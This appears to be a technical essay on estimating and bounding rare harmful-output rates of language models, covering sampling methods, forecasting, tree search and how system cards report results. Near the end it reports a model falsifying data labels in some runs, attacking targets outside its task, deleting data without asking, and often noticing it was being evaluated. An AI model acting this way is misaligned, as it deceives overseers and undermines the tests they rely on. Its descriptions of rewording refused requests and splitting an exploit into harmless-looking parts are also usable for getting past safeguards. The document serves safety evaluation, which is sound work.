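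Some developers can gather evidence by releasing a system gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small fleet of cars operates first. Each safe period supports a stronger prediction about the next one, which can then involve more cars. The early cars still expose people to a risk that nobody has bounded tightly.

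Littlewood and Strigini later argued that good design practice is better evidence that software has no relevant faults than that it has some particular low failure rate. If testers can justify 90% confidence that a small component is fault-free, it has at least a 90% chance of handling any number of requests without failing, whereas a component with a constant failure rate above zero eventually fails. This reasoning suits a short access rule much better than a language model, because a model's output is random and a harmful answer is rarely impossible.

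### Why severity doesn't change the bound

The bound on a failure rate doesn't depend on how severe the failure is. After 299 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is 1% whether the failure is a rude answer or help with a nerve agent. Severity matters when someone decides what failure rate to tolerate.

Two hypothetical chatbots each fail on 0.1% of requests. Every failure of the first costs $10, so its average cost is one cent per request. Nearly all of the second chatbot's failures are harmless, but one failure in a million causes a $10 billion disaster. Its average cost is $10 per request, a thousand times higher. A test of a few thousand prompts would almost certainly not tell them apart. At a million requests a day, the second chatbot would cause a disaster about once every 1,000 days.

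Testers need a separate bound on the failure rate for each level of severity, just as Kalra and Paddock give separate figures for crashes, injuries and deaths. If a disaster causes $10 billion in damage, keeping the average cost to one cent per request requires a disaster rate of at most 10⁻¹². Showing that takes about three trillion trials without a disaster. If nobody can put an upper limit on the damage from one failure, limiting the failure rate does not limit the average damage unless the rate is zero.

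The expected number of failures can also be the wrong measure when a single failure is unacceptable. A system expected to fail once over its lifetime still has a 63% chance of failing at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 trials without a failure for every future request. Gradual release doesn't solve this problem, because the first failure may be the catastrophe the developer wanted to prevent.

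Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the rest of the system so that safety doesn't require such a reliable computer. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any greater safety has to come from separate backup mechanisms. For a chatbot, testers could support a limit of one failure in 10,000 trials by running about 30,000 trials without a failure. They would still need evidence that the chatbot and its backup rarely fail together, and testing alone can't provide that evidence if the joint failure is sufficiently rare.

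## Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Counting failures in a batch uses only whether the judge flagged each answer. Developers who can see a language model's internals can also use the probability it calculates for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. With this information, testers can study failure rates far lower than a batch with no failures can establish. The methods require further assumptions, and most cover the answers to one fixed prompt rather than a distribution of prompts.

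### Sampling from a model that fails more often

If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 tries, a batch of 500 answers will probably contain no harmful ones. Importance sampling draws the answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects the estimated failure rate for the alteration. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models, using an altered version that refuses less often.

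Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and A(x) the probability that the altered one does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model's failure probability on this prompt is

r = Σ P(x)h(x) = Σ A(x) × [P(x)/A(x)] × h(x), summing over all answers

The second sum is an average over answers from the altered model. Testers can therefore draw k answers from that model and calculate

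estimate of r = (1/k) Σ [P(x_i)/A(x_i)] h(x_i), summing over the k answers

If the altered model gives the harmful answer 20% of the time, the ratio P/A is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 answers will be harmful. Exactly 100 would give the correct estimate, 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, but the count varies, so the estimate will typically be off by about 9%. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers to be that precise.

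In practice, the method saves far fewer samples because a prompt has many possible harmful answers with different ratios, and a few large ratios can dominate the sum. A strongly altered model produces more harmful answers, but the original would hardly ever write many of them, so those add almost nothing to the estimate. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of their prompts to choose the alteration that should give the steadiest estimates. Their results from 500 to 1,000 answers per prompt generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many.

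This agreement could be checked only on prompts for which plain sampling had found at least one harmful answer. Some of the estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check with 10,000 plain samples. It seems reasonable to trust the method's estimates down to about one in 10,000 on these models and to treat much smaller ones as rough.

The method also works for milder failures. Angell and colleagues tested two models on 20 leading questions designed to bring out flattery and 20 designed to bring out invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

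### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues also measured how often models comply with harmful requests when asked repeatedly without any jailbreak. They gave five small open models 313 such requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. The table compares a single answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
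|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 would look almost the same to a tester who took one answer per request, but after 10,000 answers per request, Llama has failed on nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4.

But the last column depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 acceptable answers. A false-alarm rate too small to notice in ordinary testing could therefore account for much of the column. People would have to read the flagged answers to rule this out. The differences between models are harder to explain this way, since the same judge scored all five.

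### A kind of failure that the sample misses

The importance sampling formula is correct on average only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by blending some of the original model's probabilities into the altered one's. Even then, some harmful answers may be too unlikely to turn up in the sample.

Suppose the model in the example also fails in a second way, with probability 0.0009, so that its true failure probability is 0.001. The alteration happens to suppress this second kind of failure, so the altered model produces it only once in 100,000 answers. In 199 of every 200 batches of 500 answers, it will not appear, and the testers will estimate a failure probability of about 0.0001, a tenth of the true figure. In the remaining batch it will appear once, with a ratio of 90, and raise the estimate to about 0.18. The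 average over all batches is correct, but almost every batch gives an estimate that is far too low.

The testers couldn't tell from the results that anything was wrong. They would see about 100 harmful answers with similar ratios, and repeating the experiment would almost certainly give a similar result. Plain sampling is slower but doesn't have this problem. A sample of 2,995 answers from the original model would include at least one failure 95% of the time.

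Every altered model has this problem, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so making some answers more likely makes others less likely. If the unknown failures are among the less likely answers, importance sampling finds them more slowly than plain sampling. Testers can guard against this by drawing half of the answers from the original model, but an upper bound on unknown kinds of failure then depends mostly on that half. Importance sampling therefore gives an estimate, and turning it into an upper bound requires a separate argument that the altered model fails in all the ways the original does.

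### Rewording the request

An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. The rewordings generally kept the same meaning and contained no jailbreaks, yet many changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimate rose from five in a trillion to 0.15% with the most harmful rewording. For another, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

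Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to pick an overestimate, so the comparison needs fresh data. Angell and colleagues drew 100 plain answers for each of 100 requests, in the original wording and in the wording that importance sampling had rated worst:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
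| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is real and large enough to matter when someone just rephrases a refused request a few times. A developer who wants to bound the risk of a dangerous request has to define a distribution of wordings for it and sample from that, because even ten thousand answers to one wording don't bound the risk from the others.

### Copying promising half-written answers

Another way to reach rare failures is to leave the model unchanged and devote more of the sampling to answers that are starting to go wrong. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method adapted from physics.

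Suppose the program starts 100 answers and gives each a weight of 1%. After a few tokens it pauses and sorts them by how close they seem to a failure. Two look suspicious, so the program replaces them with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 2%, or 0.04% each. It also cuts the other 98 answers to 50, which share the remaining 98%. Then the original model continues all 100, and the program repeats the process at later pauses. If one of the copies ends in a failure, it adds 0.04% to the estimate, whereas one failure among 100 ordinary answers would add 1%.

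Copying and deleting never change a group's total weight on average, so bad sorting only makes the estimate less precise; it is still correct on average. Liu and colleagues sort by the model's internal representations, which requires access to them. They also point out that testers can redefine failure afterwards and reuse the same answers. This may not work with importance sampling, since a model altered to produce insults may hardly ever produce threats.

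*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, to a model's internal activations, because text consists of discrete units and is hard to handle directly. These methods share importance sampling's main weakness. A typical run will miss a failure that begins like an ordinary answer and goes wrong only in its last sentence, because nothing earlier in the answer leads the program to copy it.

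### Forecasting from near misses

A developer usually wants to know about prompts that nobody has sent yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst prompt in a large deployment from a small test. They call the probability that a given prompt produces the failure its elicitation probability, r. Even when a test produces no failures, elicitation probabilities distinguish a prompt that would fail once in 100 tries from one that would fail once in a billion.

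They convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log r), which rises as r rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives conditions under which the highest scores follow a standard pattern named after Emil Gumbel. In that case the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at the top end:

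log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one prompt in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives −(log n + b)/a.

The line has a simple meaning in terms of r. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent of the highest r shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an r above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has an r above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

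| One prompt in … | has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The test would almost certainly contain no failures, but the forecast is that a million prompts will include one that fails about once in 15 tries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics in dangerous chemistry and biology. They tested 100 to 1,000 prompts and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most of these experiments, they saved computation by measuring the model's probability of producing one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any answers.

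The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the test had 900 prompts and the deployment 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. For the average to be 1.7 when 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5, which is too inaccurate to be useful.

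They also forecast the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the sentence, if the model answers each prompt once. This chance can be high even when no single prompt has a high elicitation probability, because small risks add up over many prompts. Forecasts from tests of 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues checked whether sampled answers contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. Checking answers this way is closer to what a developer cares about, though it took 100 to 500 answers for each of 10,000 prompts on a topic.

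For a safety claim, the direction of the errors matters most. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A 95% upper limit should be too low at most 5% of the time, so the forecasts can be used as estimates but not as upper limits. Jones and colleagues suggest adding a measure of uncertainty, but their method doesn't include one.

Their forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. They tested the forecasts only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They think the line could extend to billions of prompts, but no one has the data to check.

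### When the forecast is too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

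They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight beyond the test. Many common distributions curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The second is that the test contains the kinds of prompts that will cause the worst failures in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum imagine that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts probably contains no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion contains about 100. The test and deployment distributions are identical in this example, so even perfect random sampling wouldn't help. The ten highest scores in the test all come from ordinary prompts, so a line through them describes only those prompts.

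No forecasting formula can fix this if scores on common prompts carry no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, and train the model so that the forecast from the test matches the highest scores in the deployment. In two artificial settings, one with a secret password and one with traps in a grid, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a median factor of 3.3. The training set must still contain the rare prompts, and a developer who has found them might prefer to test them directly. However, Schwarzer and Niekum argue that provoking many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

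Angell and colleagues connected the two lines of work. Jones and colleagues had mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence because estimating the probability of any harmful answer took too many samples. Importance sampling makes that estimate cheaper. Angell and colleagues pooled their 7,725 rewordings, used a random 30% as the test and predicted the worst prompt among the rest. If F(t) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

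1 − F(t)^n

They took F directly from the test prompts instead of fitting a Gumbel line, and found that the predictions matched the held-out prompts well.

This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. Above the highest value in the test, F equals 1 and the predicted chance is zero, so the method can't predict anything worse than what already occurred in the test. A random split also puts rewordings of nearly every request on both sides, so the result doesn't show how well the method would predict answers to unfamiliar requests.

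### Adding up the probabilities of harmful answers

All the methods so far leave some doubt about their results. Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on a model's failure probability that is certain to hold if the judge is right, so it needs no confidence level.

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The first token is a choice among branches, each branch splits again at the second token, and every complete path is one answer. If the tokens on a three-token path have probabilities of 10%, 2% and 50%, the model gives that answer with probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.1%. Suppose a search finds that this answer and another with probability 0.03% are both harmful. The model can't give both at once, so their probabilities add up to 0.13%. Any harmful answers the search missed can only add to this, so the failure probability is at least 0.13%.

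The full tree is far too large to explore, so Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activity to choose promising branches. If this guides the search poorly, the bound is lower than it could have been but still true. They also assume that an answer with a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows, so they can stop there and count the probability of the whole branch. This assumption is true by definition if the judge looks for forbidden words, but it may be false if the judge reads the whole answer and accepts a dangerous statement that the model later corrects.

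They compared the search with the Clopper-Pearson interval on four prompts, using three-word blacklists as the judge for three of them. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total. These are the results at temperature 1, when the model chose among its 20 likeliest tokens:

| Prompt and model | Lower bound from the search | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| First, Phi-4 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0–28.4% |
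| Second, Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0–5.2% |
| Third, Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0–9.2% |
| Fourth, Llama 3.2 3B | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0–11.9% |

Plain sampling found no harmful answers in any setting, so its lower bound was always zero. The search found at least one in nearly every setting, and its highest lower bound was about one in 750,000.

The budget was very small for plain sampling. Judging from the upper limits, sampling produced between about 11 and 95 complete answers per setting, and a larger batch would lower those limits quickly. The two methods also give different kinds of bounds, a lower one from the search and an upper one from sampling. For the second prompt, the search shows that the probability is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷ and sampling shows that it is probably below 5.2%, so the true value could be anywhere in a range of more than 100,000 to one.

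A lower bound can disprove a safety claim. The lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the second prompt refutes a claim that the model fails on it at most once in ten million answers, and anyone can inspect the harmful answers the search found. But the bound can't support a claim that the model fails at most once in a million answers, because the failure probability could still be 3%. A search that finds nothing gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of every model. To treat an unsuccessful search as a sign of safety, testers would need to know how often the same search succeeds on models that do fail, as they would for a failed attack campaign.

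### Bounds from both sides

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gets an upper bound from the same kind of tree by also adding up the probability of acceptable answers. It divides the total probability among confirmed failures, confirmed acceptable answers and unresolved branches. The failure probability is at least the probability of the confirmed failures. It is at most that amount plus the probability of the unresolved branches, since all of them could end in failure.

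In one example, a toy model writes computer commands, and any answer with a forbidden command is a failure. After running the model eight times, the program has confirmed that answers with 58% of the total probability are acceptable and answers with 9% are failures. The other 33% is in unresolved branches, so the failure probability is between 9% and 42%. If the program counts a failure as soon as a forbidden command appears, the lower bound rises to 17%.

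BEAVER always explores the most probable unresolved branch, and stops when every remaining branch is less likely than a chosen cut-off. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches the cut-off with fewer runs of the model. The judge can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

BEAVER tested how likely five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters were to leak private email addresses, write insecure code or write toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts with instructions that pushed the model to misbehave. A prompt counted as risky if its failure probability was provably above 10%, and safe if it was provably 10% or less. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline and used less than a quarter of the computation. The baseline samples random answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones.

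That baseline is weak because it doesn't use the sampled answers to infer anything about the unseen ones. For three of the five models, the average failure probability on the toxicity prompts was above 60%. If seven of ten random answers to a prompt are toxic, the Clopper-Pearson method puts the failure probability above 39% with 95% confidence. BEAVER's bounds are certain, unlike those from ordinary statistics, but for prompts like these a small chance of error would usually be acceptable.

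Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented Nazeri and colleagues' search and ran it on 50 prompts from each of two tasks. BEAVER also did better than this search with the same computation per prompt. On one model's toxicity prompts, BEAVER identified 47 as risky, while the search identified 20. The search identified no prompts as safe on either task because it produces no upper bound.

### How far the two-sided bounds reach

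BEAVER works best when a few answers account for nearly all the probability. Email addresses are short and predictable, and for each model the unresolved share averaged at most 4.3% after 15 to 26 runs. On insecure code, where answers had up to 32 tokens, 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts remained undecided, depending on the model.

More computation shrinks the unresolved share only slowly. For one model's code prompts, lowering the cut-off from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ and then to 10⁻⁴ reduced the average unresolved share from 39% to 25% and then 15%, and each step took more than five times as many runs as the one before. If that trend continued, the share would still be above 0.1% after ten more such steps. BEAVER can therefore show whether a prompt fails more than 10% of the time, but on tasks like this one it cannot realistically prove that the failure probability is below one in 1,000.

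The method works more easily with narrower output settings. When the same model used a lower temperature and chose only among its most likely tokens, nine of the 300 code prompts remained undecided. This result holds if a company fixes those settings on its own servers, but anyone can change the settings once the model's weights are public.

Longer answers are a bigger obstacle, because the number of branches grows with every token and a useful chatbot answer often has hundreds of tokens. For models that reason before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning at random and bound only the short answer that follows, so the overall result is again statistical.

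The paper also uses sampling to extend its results from single prompts to a distribution. Since BEAVER always gives the same verdict on a prompt, each of the 300 random prompts is a trial with two possible outcomes, risky or not, and the Clopper-Pearson interval applies. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email distribution are risky for each of the five models. This is a lower limit because undecided prompts count as not risky; an upper limit requires counting them as risky. Qwen3-4B had no undecided email prompts, so both ends of its 45% to 57% interval are valid.

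### Choosing a method

For rare failures of an unknown kind, none of these methods gives a useful upper bound with less computation than plain sampling. They are more useful for finding out early that a claim is false. A developer who wants to show that a model fails on a dangerous prompt at most once in 10,000 answers could first run a tree search, or importance sampling with 500 answers. If either produces evidence of a higher rate, the developer can avoid generating about 30,000 plain answers. Otherwise, the developer still needs to generate them to support the claim.

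| Method | Applies to | Access needed | Main assumptions, besides a reliable judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling with Clopper-Pearson | Any trials | Answers only | Independent trials from the stated distribution | Upper and lower limits with stated confidence |
| Importance sampling | One prompt | Model weights | The altered model often produces every important kind of failure | Estimate |
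| Weighted ensemble | One prompt | Internal representations | Half-written answers show signs of the coming failure | Estimate |
| Gumbel-tail forecast | Many new prompts | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | Same distribution, a straight tail, no unseen kinds of prompt, no adaptive attackers | Estimate |
| Tree search for failures | One prompt | Model weights | A harmful beginning stays harmful | Certain lower bound |
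| BEAVER | One prompt with short answers | Token probabilities | A judge with fixed verdicts, a maximum answer length | Certain lower and upper bounds, often far apart |

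## Writing the claim: a worked example

A hypothetical laboratory wants to know how often its assistant gives usable help with fraud. It tunes a filter on one batch of requests, then freezes the model, the filter and all the settings. For the test, it draws 3,000 new prompts independently from a pool of fraud requests that people sent to an earlier model, and samples five responses to each. An AI judge flags none of the 15,000 responses.

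The laboratory also picks 30 people at random from a large register of security testers. They work separately and share nothing, and each has one day and 200 messages in which to get the assistant to plan a complete fraud. Human reviewers read all the transcripts and find that all 30 campaigns failed. The laboratory fixed both sample sizes in advance.

### From counts to limits

For the first test, a trial is one prompt, and it fails if any of its five responses fails. The laboratory assumes that the judge has an 80% chance of flagging a failing prompt. It also assumes that no request is more than ten times as likely among fraud requests in deployment as in the pool.

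| What the limit covers | Calculation | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a flagged response | 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) | 0.1% |
| Prompts with a real failure | 0.1% / 0.8 | 0.125% |
| Fraud requests in deployment | 0.125% × 10 | 1.25% |
| Successful campaigns | 1 − 0.05^(1/30) | 9.5% |

The limit is 0.1%, based on the 3,000 prompts. Because each prompt was tested with five responses, the limit also applies to users who try the same request up to five times. Treating the 15,000 responses as separate trials would give a limit of 0.02%, which is too low. A system that always fails on 0.05% of prompts also fails on 0.05% of responses, yet it has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 prompts.

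The first three limits come from the same batch, and if the first is true, the next two follow from the assumptions. The three therefore share a single 5% chance of error. The campaign limit comes from a different sample and has its own 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one of the two tests gives a false limit is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, so all the limits hold together with at least 90% confidence. For 95% confidence in all the limits together, the laboratory would calculate each test's limit at 97.5%, which raises the deployment limit to 1.54% and the campaign limit to 11.6%.

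This confidence accounts only for random sampling error. The calculation treats the judge's sensitivity of 0.8 and the ratio of 10 as known. If the 0.8 were estimated from the judge catching 16 of 20 known failures, the deployment limit would rise to about 1.7% and the joint confidence would fall to 85%.

The laboratory also has to measure the judge's sensitivity on failures that get past the finished filter. Suppose that without the filter, 100 prompts would fail and the judge would catch 80 of them. A filter tuned on the same judge's verdicts might block 79 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Of the 21 failures that remain, the judge catches one. Its sensitivity is now about 5%, and the deployment limit is 21%.

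### A statement the results support

The laboratory could write:

> The laboratory tested the frozen March release on 3,000 independent draws from its pool of fraud requests, with five responses to each. The judge flagged none. With 95% confidence, at most 0.125% of requests from this pool produce usable help with fraud within five responses, assuming that the judge catches 80% of such cases. If no request is more than ten times as likely among fraud requests in deployment as it is in the pool, the limit in deployment is 1.25%. In a separate test, 30 independent testers each had one day and 200 messages, and none obtained a complete fraud plan. With 95% confidence, such an attempt succeeds at most 9.5% of the time. Given the assumptions, all three limits hold together with at least 90% confidence. They apply only to the March release.

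A press release based on the same results might read:

> Our assistant withstood 21,000 attacks without giving a single harmful answer. We are 95% sure that it fails less than 0.02% of the time in real use, and hackers have less than a 0.05% chance of breaking it. It is safe to release.

| Phrase | Error |
|---|---|
| "21,000 attacks" | This adds 15,000 responses to 6,000 campaign messages. The laboratory ran 3,000 trials of one kind and 30 of another. |
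| "without giving a single harmful answer" | The judge flagged no answers, but it misses one failing prompt in five. |
| "95% sure" | The 95% describes how often the method gives a true limit. It isn't the probability that this limit is true. |
| "less than 0.02%" | This treats responses to the same prompt as independent and ignores the judge's misses. The limit for the pool is 0.125%. |
| "in real use" | The deployment limit is 1.25%. It depends on the assumed ratio and covers only fraud requests. |
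| "less than a 0.05% chance" | This counts messages as trials. The limit is 9.5% per campaign, for attackers with similar skills and the same budget. |
| "safe to release" | The tests covered one kind of harm, and a release decision also depends on how much damage each failure does. |

The counts behind the press release are accurate, but the two failure rates it states are about 60 and 190 times lower than the limits the tests support.

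### When the details change

If the judge flags responses to two of the prompts, the deployment limit roughly doubles, to 2.6%. If it flags two responses to the same prompt, k is 1 and the limit is 2.0%. Neither figure applies once the laboratory patches the failures.

The table shows what happens to the limits in these cases and when the laboratory tunes on the test batch itself. All figures use the same sensitivity of 0.8 and ratio of 10.

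| Case | Limit on flagged prompts | Limit on failures in the pool | Limit in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen system, no failures | 0.10% | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| Frozen system, one failing prompt | 0.16% | 0.20% | 2.0% |
| Frozen system, two failing prompts | 0.21% | 0.26% | 2.6% |
| Refusal threshold tuned on the batch | 0.10% | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| Ten filter parameters tuned on the batch, convex problem | 0.52% | 0.65% | 6.5% |
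| Automatic patching loop, five cases determine the result | 1.5% | 1.9% | 19% |
| Developers read the results and patch freely | none | none | none |

The threshold case assumes that the laboratory froze the classifier beforehand. In the last case, it needs a fresh batch.

A new model version also needs a new test. The test can reuse the 3,000 prompts if nobody used them or the earlier results to build the new version. The campaigns are harder to repeat. If the same 30 people return, they will use what they learned from the old version, and the new limit will apply to attackers with that experience. CSET points out that results can change with the members of the red team as well as with the model and its guardrails.

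New versions can arrive quickly. Anthropic upgraded Claude Fable from 5.1 to 5.2 69 days after the date on the system card for 5.1.

### A reporting checklist

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for developers to complete for each model and each category of harm. The template has no field for the judge's sensitivity, tuning on the test batch or the rule for when to stop testing. The checklist below condenses the template and adds these three items.

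| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The harm, and what counts as a failure | A different definition gives a different failure rate for the same system. |
| The exact version, filters and settings | The limit covers only the system that the testers froze. |
| The source of the prompts, and the attackers' skills and budget | These determine which inputs and attackers the limit covers. |
| The trial unit, n and k in that unit, and the responses per prompt | Readers can then recalculate the limit and notice mixed units. |
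| The correlation between trials, or an upper bound on it | Related trials provide less evidence than their number suggests. |
| The exact upper limit, its confidence, and whether it is one-sided | "No failures" can describe ten trials or ten thousand. |
| The judge's sensitivity, and how the testers measured it | Missed failures make the system look safer. |
| Anything tuned on these trials, and the stopping rule | Either can make the stated confidence false. |
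| The same attackers' success rates against an unsafe model and an acceptable one | Weak attackers fail against unsafe systems too, and very strong ones may break both. |
| The assumed link between test and deployment | Without one, the limit covers only the test distribution. |
| The strongest claim the results support | Readers may otherwise infer a stronger one. |

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack success rate has a definite meaning only once testers specify the criteria for success, the distribution of harmful goals and the conditions of the attack. The first and third items cover these requirements.

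For the last item, Kaur provides a "claims ladder", which ranks claims by the number of clean trials they need. The lowest claim, an upper limit on the failure rate, can be made from a clean batch of any size. The number needed for the higher claims depends on how often an unsafe system would fail, again assuming that an acceptable system fails half as often. If an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts, 3,000 clean prompts support the highest claim, that the odds of the system being unsafe have fallen by a factor of 100. If it fails on 0.01%, the same 3,000 prompts support only the upper limit.

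At 0.1%, the claim depends on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge were perfect, 3,000 clean prompts would be enough to claim that an unsafe system had less than a 5% chance of passing. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the laboratory can make only the next weaker claim, that the odds have at least halved (they have fallen by a factor of 3.3).

### Two system cards from September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives exact counts for several results, which Kaur rarely found in older disclosures. In one test, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra write the final turn of each. A monitor flagged 34 of these turns for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The card doesn't give an upper limit on the rate of such flags, but the counts imply a 95% limit of 0.083% for Astra if the tasks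 were independent draws.

None of the turns received the highest severity rating, which is for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. This gives an upper limit of about one in 18,000 on the rate of such flags. A reader would need to know the monitor's sensitivity to turn either figure into a limit on misbehaviour. OpenAI cautions that internal tasks differ from customers' tasks, and treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use.

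The same card shows why a very low limit can be weak evidence. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, which gives a limit of 0.015% for that task with that prompt. But in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Because of this high awareness and the limited testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

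Small changes in the wording of the instructions also affected the failure rate. In simulated security tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

OpenAI reports 95% intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests and shows how resistance to adaptive attackers falls as their budget grows. Its table of simulated office tasks is less informative because it gives Astra a 0.0% rate of destructive actions without the number of trials. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

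Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reports percentages. On harmful requests in seven languages, Fable gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% with the one used on Anthropic's website. The failure rate was about 11 times higher without the system prompt, so a reader has to know whether a product uses it. Both figures have a margin of error, but the table doesn't give the number of prompts.

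Some perfect scores are reported without a margin of error. In simulated conversations about child safety, Fable with the website's prompt scored 100%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 99%, plus or minus 2%. If there were 100 independent conversations, a perfect score would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

For a new test on influence operations, such as running networks of fake accounts, Anthropic does describe the sample, which has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Passing all 160 conversations would give an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.9% if the conversations were independent, but 17% if those from the same scenario always passed or failed together.

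The card reports that Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests testing Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and obtained no complete working exploit from Fable alone. Counting every request as an independent trial gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the failure rate, while counting the whole effort as one campaign gives 95%. A reader would need the number of independent campaigns to find the right figure between these extremes, but the card doesn't report it.

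The number of failures in that test also depends on how failure is defined. In four sessions, the testers got a working exploit by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests and having a less capable model supply the critical steps. Anthropic doesn't count these as jailbreaks, because its policy allows the individual requests and it expects weaker models to produce comparable results unaided. An evaluator concerned with what an attacker can achieve using several models might count all four.

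### The bound inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The laboratory's main claim might be that releasing the assistant would increase fraud only slightly. The 1.25% and 9.5% limits support different parts of that argument.

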